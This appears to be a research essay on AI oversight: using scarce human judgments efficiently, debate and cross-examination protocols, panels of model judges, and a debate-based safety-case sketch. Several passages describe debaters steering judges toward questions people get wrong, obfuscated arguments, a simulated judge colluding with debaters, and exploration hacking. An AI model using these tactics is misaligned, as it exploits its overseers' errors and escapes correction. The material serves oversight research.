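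The correction estimates how often people are right, but it doesn't identify which of the model's verdicts are wrong. Training favours arguments that the model judge wrongly rewards, so arguments that were too rare to affect the original average can become common. Subtracting six points from every reward wouldn't discourage them, because the ranking of arguments would stay the same.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show how to adjust for some changes between the labelled and unlabelled data. If long debates become twice as common, researchers can give the long debates in the human sample twice the weight. This works only if researchers know how much the frequency of each kind of debate has changed, and if people still judge a given debate as they did before. If training produces a kind of argument that was absent from the old debates, the human sample contains no examples of it to reweight.

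The developer therefore needs a new random sample of human judgments after training, and preferably several during it. Collecting 200 judgments at each of five stages would require 1,000 in total. The old human judgments are then useful only for setting λ. Because the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, an outdated λ widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The developer also has to use the same model judge throughout each comparison. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change a score even when the judged material stays the same.

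### Screening debates with models

Models can also save human time by discarding unsuitable debates before people see them. Liu and colleagues screened their detective debates this way. They planned for five people to judge each manipulated debate, so each ineffective one screened out saved five participants.

Screening manipulations with model judges before testing them on people changes what the study measures. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidate manipulations would work on people, 30 would work on models, and 15 would work on both. If a team keeps only the 30 that work on models, half of those will work on people, compared with 30% of all candidates. The team will also discard the 15 that work on people but not on models. A study with only model judges would miss the same 15, and finding them is the best reason to include human participants.

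A team can remove the bias and keep most of the saving by also showing people some of the rejected debates. In this example, it could test all 30 debates that passed and a random 20 of the 70 that failed, counting each of those 20 as 3.5 debates. The team would then test 50 debates instead of 100 and could still estimate how often unscreened manipulations work, though less precisely.

Screening debates for quality has a similar problem. Liu's team required both sides of every debate to meet a standard. In real use, the honest debater will sometimes argue badly, as happened in nearly half of the human debates that Michael's judges got wrong. Removing such cases shows how debate works when both debaters argue well, which is worth knowing, but it will probably overstate how well the whole system works.

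### Reusing transcripts

Researchers can also show the same finished debates to many judges. Liu's team needed only 68 debates for 369 judges. They saved more work by changing only the manipulated speeches between versions of a story and reusing the rest. Future teams could give the same transcripts to new groups of people or to new models.

Because the other side's speeches were reused unchanged, its rebuttal answered the original argument and not the manipulated one. A live opponent could have pointed out that the jargon was empty or the dilemma false. The main result, an 8.6-point shift, may therefore overstate the effect of these manipulations when the opponent can respond, as debate is supposed to allow. Rewriting the rebuttal as well would test this, but would make the comparison less controlled.

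Five people who read the same debate also provide less information than five who read different ones. If the chance of a correct verdict varies between debates as in the earlier example, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 20 points, five judgments of one debate provide about as much information as 2.8 judgments of separate debates. Reusing a debate saves money only if producing and checking one costs more than recruiting a judge. Judges reading a fixed transcript also can't ask questions, and the transcript can leak, as published answer keys can.

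### Stopping early

A study can end early if researchers decide in advance when they will look at the data and how strong the evidence must be to stop. For example, a team can test its results halfway through and again at the end, and keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by counting a result as significant only if p is below about 0.029 each time. To detect the difference between 60% and 70% accuracy with 80% power, the team may need up to about 394 judgments per protocol, compared with 355 if it tested only at the end. But it has a 46% chance of stopping at 197, so it needs about 303 on average.

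If there is no difference, the study nearly always runs to the end and costs more than an ordinary one. Early stopping also exaggerates effects. In this example, studies that stop halfway will show an average gap of about 14 points when the true gap is 10. Researchers should say that they stopped early and adjust their estimate for it. The method suits studies that recruit judges gradually. On Prolific, where hundreds of people can finish in a day, the team would have to pause recruitment to look at the data.

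### Panels of model judges

Using several model judges costs little, and it seems natural to trust a verdict more when ten models agree on it. But the models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for nine model judges, which makes them worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten other judges at 3.51, and finds that changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors.

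Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 when they sampled the same judge several times on a difficult set of comparisons. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Shared errors do the most harm when researchers count each vote as a separate observation. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that counting the votes separately can change a study's statistical conclusion.

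A panel is safer in a prediction-powered study, where its average counts as a single prediction per debate. If averaging raises the correlation with people, the same number of human judgments gives a more precise estimate. If the models share an error that people don't make, the random human sample corrects for it, and the only effect is a wider interval. Without human judgments, researchers couldn't detect the error from the votes, because when a debate has two possible answers, nine judges who are all wrong are also unanimous and would appear most certain.

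## Whether human experiments are the limiting step

Human judgments are expensive, and statistical methods can stretch them only so far, so it matters how much oversight research depends on getting more of them. The argument that human experiments are the limiting step goes like this:

1. An oversight method has to work for the judges who will use it.
2. Some of those judges will be people.
3. Nobody can work out people's errors from theory or from models, so researchers have to measure them.
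4. The experiments that measure them are scarce.
5. Therefore, this scarcity limits progress.

Hardly anyone would dispute that an oversight method has to work for its judges, and experiments with human participants are clearly slow and few. It is less clear that the judges will be human, or that researchers have to measure human error directly. The conclusion that these experiments are the limiting step also assumes that nothing else the research needs is scarcer than human judgments.

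### The case from AISI

Voudouris and colleagues argue that alignment is largely a human problem because developers rely on human judgment at every stage. People curate training data, express the preferences that models learn from, audit finished systems and supervise them at work. Yet researchers have hardly examined the psychology of these judgments. The team names five bottlenecks in human supervision:

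- biased judgment that depends on context
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning, which a supervisor needs when comparing what a system did with what it could have done
- limited expertise for verifying work

A limit on supervision doesn't necessarily limit research. It is already well known that human attention runs out, so experiments are needed only to find out how much this weakens supervision and which protocols still work despite it. Experiments that rely on an answer key also can't settle questions about contested values, because those questions have no answer key.

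In their workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point to decades of psychological research on distorted judgment. For example, adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer. They write that such distortions contaminate the feedback used to train commercial AI systems, but that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text. The research suggests that theory can predict some human errors. But theory predicts their direction better than their size. Liu's team tested four plausible ways to manipulate judges, but 369 people were too few to show which methods worked.

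AISI lists experiments it wants someone to run. Several would study human error, for example by testing whether raters do better when they spend more time on fewer items, or whether non-experts can tell from a model's tone when to trust it. Others would study whole protocols, including one to test whether cross-examination stops debaters from exploiting ambiguous language and another to measure how much small changes in the inputs affect the outcome.

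The list also includes the first human test of prover-estimator debate. In this protocol, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). The protocol should make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy.

AISI's reason for using people in protocol tests is too weak to show that human experiments are the limiting step. Its agenda recommends human participants where language models cannot yet carry out a protocol, so people are substitutes for models. The research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team likewise calls for tests of debate with "human participants and/or current AI systems". Only some of that agenda's open problems are specifically about people, such as how to organise human decisions on subclaims during training.

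### What the Alignment Project has funded

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants were announced on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

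An average grant would therefore more than cover the $230,880 for 104 expert judges. The 60 projects include some in cognitive science, but none of the three described in the announcement is a study of human judges. Those three are an AI system designed to be honest about its evidence, an application of the economics of incentives to AI, and a more predictable training method. The announcement included a promise of a second round in the summer of 2026. The fund has since closed to applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

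### Whether the judges will be people

Developers may use earlier models to judge later ones, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. If this becomes normal, models will give nearly all the verdicts in training, and few people will do the job that studies of human judges examine.

However, people will still judge AI systems after training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. This situation is much like consultancy, which made Carro's participants more confident but not more accurate.

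Someone also has to check the model judge, and for tasks without an answer key, the best available standard may be the conclusions of careful, well-informed people. Using model judges in training would then shift human work from judging training debates to validating the judge, which requires fewer judgments but more care with each.

### Fewer human judgments per debate

Theory could also reduce the human time each debate needs. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the question or the transcript, to reach the right verdict.

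The savings come from a form of cross-examination. Alice carries out a calculation of s elementary steps and writes down the result of each one. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, which takes log₂(s) bits, then checks that step by reading its result and its two inputs. The total is at most

log₂(s) + 3

For a calculation with a trillion steps, this is 43 bits. If Alice made a mistake, Bob can point to it, and if she didn't, any step he chooses will pass the check.

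Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input's length for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. They give about 20 bits as the practical figure for a million-bit input. This is the minimum for questions that depend on the whole input, and the trillion-step example shows that the number can be higher, though still very small.

Most of these bits only determine where the judge looks, so she makes a single small judgment. If that took five minutes instead of half an hour, the 2,080 judgments in the earlier expert study would take 173 hours instead of 1,040. But the study would still need all 2,080, because its precision depends on the number of judgments, not how long each takes.

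The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models are as efficient, and how questions about human values would affect the number of queries. An efficient protocol also makes human error more important, because if the whole debate depends on one check, a mistake on that check decides the outcome.

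Related theory treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question the protocol sends it. Both *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) aim to minimize how often the oracle is consulted. Real people are less reliable than such an oracle. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, which experts may disagree about even after it has been separated from a larger question. Breaking up a task still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

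*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. The user has to supply both rates, which someone must first measure. If they are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 0.2% of the time. But if the person misunderstands the claim in the same way every round, the rounds aren't independent and repeating them may achieve little.

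### Judge hacking in recursive debate

In recursive debate, the debaters split a disputed claim into parts, pick one part to argue about, and repeat this until the remaining question is small enough for a judge to decide. A test of the judge's average accuracy can be badly misleading, because the debaters influence which questions she sees.

Suppose 1% of the small questions in a test are about conditional probability, and people always judge those wrongly and the rest correctly. If a dishonest debater learns to steer half of all debates to those questions, judges will decide half the debates wrongly, although they are as good at judging as before. In general, if training makes no question more than k times as common, an error rate of ε can rise to at most kε. Here ε is 1% and k is 50, and researchers have no obvious way to limit k in advance.

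Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions people normally receive (the natural distribution) from those debaters produce once they have learned to play well (the induced distribution). Good accuracy on the natural distribution doesn't establish safety, because the induced questions could fall almost entirely within the small share that people get wrong. Researchers can observe the induced questions by recording what trained debaters send to the judge, but they have to train the debaters first. A study of untrained debaters therefore can't show how accurately people will answer the induced questions.

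Judges can even answer every question correctly and still produce a false verdict. In OpenAI's physics debate, "the iceberg" has two meanings, so this could happen if a different judge answered each question. One judge would correctly agree that the iceberg's displacement increases. The other, using the other meaning, would correctly agree that an increase would make the tub overflow. Buhl and colleagues warn that judges who see only the final questions may miss such a switch. Prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, has no defence against it.

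### Protocols that tolerate human error

Irving suggests designing protocols that still work when people make some mistakes. The designer assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but doesn't know which ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a debate in which Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a classifier that selects up to a fraction ε of questions, and he can replace the human answers to those questions with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such replacement. In practice, she would need several lines of argument that don't all depend on the same human judgments.

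Nobody could write out a classifier that covers every possible question, so Irving would use a saved copy of Bob. The copy accepts or rejects each question and then returns to its saved state, so earlier questions can't affect its answers. The protocol also tests the copy on random questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many.

If this worked, designers would need a single number, ε, instead of a complete list of human biases. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison, but this would itself be an expensive human experiment. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", and it would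 set the tolerance by whether the system can still make progress on useful work instead of by how often people are wrong.

Another comment objected to the rule itself, because the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, and Bob might then be able to reject every human answer that Alice needs. Measuring ε on the questions that arise in debate might help, but researchers can't know the distribution of those questions before training debaters.

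### What a safety case needs to know about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The company trains the agent through debate and wants to show that it rarely gives wrong answers and that its few errors couldn't add up to a disaster.

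In the sketch, the judge during training is a model that simulates human judges. The developer has to show that people's systematic errors stay within some limit, and that the simulation's judgments don't differ too much from people's. Random mistakes should largely cancel out over training. If people are systematically wrong on 5% of questions and the simulation disagrees with them on 3%, the simulation is wrong on at most 8%. Both limits have to hold for the questions that trained debaters raise.

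Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates to gather evidence about how people judge. In fields such as mathematics, researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers, but people may judge differently in fields without known answers. In those fields, researchers could check only whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. Buhl and colleagues also don't know what level of systematic error would be low enough, and they expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the safety case.

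Even a modest guarantee requires a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that people are systematically wrong on fewer than 1% of a certain kind of question, researchers would need to test 299 randomly chosen questions and find no systematic errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. They would also need several people to answer each question, to distinguish shared errors from individual mistakes. With five people per question, they would need 1,495 judgments for one kind of question.

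The simulation could also deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. In a comment on the sketch, marie db imagined a judge model much less capable than the debaters, because it would need human-level ability only in a narrow field. A weaker model might be unable to scheme, but it would still have to match people closely enough to pass the accuracy test.

### Shortages that more judges would not fix

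Suppose a study takes ten months: four to find and check the questions, two to get the debaters arguing well, and four to recruit judges and collect their verdicts. Even with an unlimited supply of free judges, it would still take six months.

The NYU code project, for example, ran short of competent dishonest debaters rather than judges. Such debaters are now easier to produce, but good questions have become harder to find, as Shi's team discovered. UK AISI's alignment team also says that alignment experiments need new datasets. It warns that oversight methods may work unusually well on tasks people can easily oversee, so even a very large human study could miss the important failures.

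The safety-case sketch has other gaps. The developer has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that training would reward, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to do this reliably and call it a major gap. They also have no evidence yet that small changes in the judges' answers would leave the final verdict unchanged. Only part of this work needs human participants, and UK AISI thinks existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists as there are now.

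Human experiments are therefore one of several limits on oversight research. The argument that they are the limiting step is much stronger for the narrower question of whether a protocol is reliable with human judges. Better theory and model judges can reduce the number of human judgments needed, but both still depend on measured human error rates.

### Which questions need people

Some experiments with people are worth running now. One of the cheapest would give two groups the same small questions with trivial differences in wording and test whether their answers differ. It wouldn't need an answer key or a dishonest debater. Researchers could also ask several experts to judge a research question and its parts separately, to see whether they agree more about the parts.

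Cross-examination has become easier to test, because experimenters can copy a model debater exactly and would need people only as judges. Studies of how people check a single model's answer are urgent, because people already do this every day.

Large human trials of prover-estimator debate can wait until researchers have shown that models can play the protocol competently. In the meantime, small pilots could test whether people understand the questions they would be asked. Measuring human error on the questions that debates actually produce has to wait for trained debaters, because their play determines those questions. Large comparisons of protocols that probably differ by only a few points can also wait, since newer debaters may make the result out of date before the study ends.

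Mathematical results about query complexity don't require human participants, and neither do experiments on whether models engage in exploration hacking. Studies of when a critic helps a weak model judge, such as *When does debate help a weak judge?*, don't require them either if developers intend to use that judge.

Researchers also do not need human participants to study how optimisation affects a protocol. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports an experiment in which models judged images. The team varied how hard the agents optimised for the judge's approval. With a frozen judge, accuracy under consultancy fell as the agents became more capable, while accuracy under debate stayed flat. When the team trained the judges as well, debate lost this advantage and was only about as effective as consultancy.
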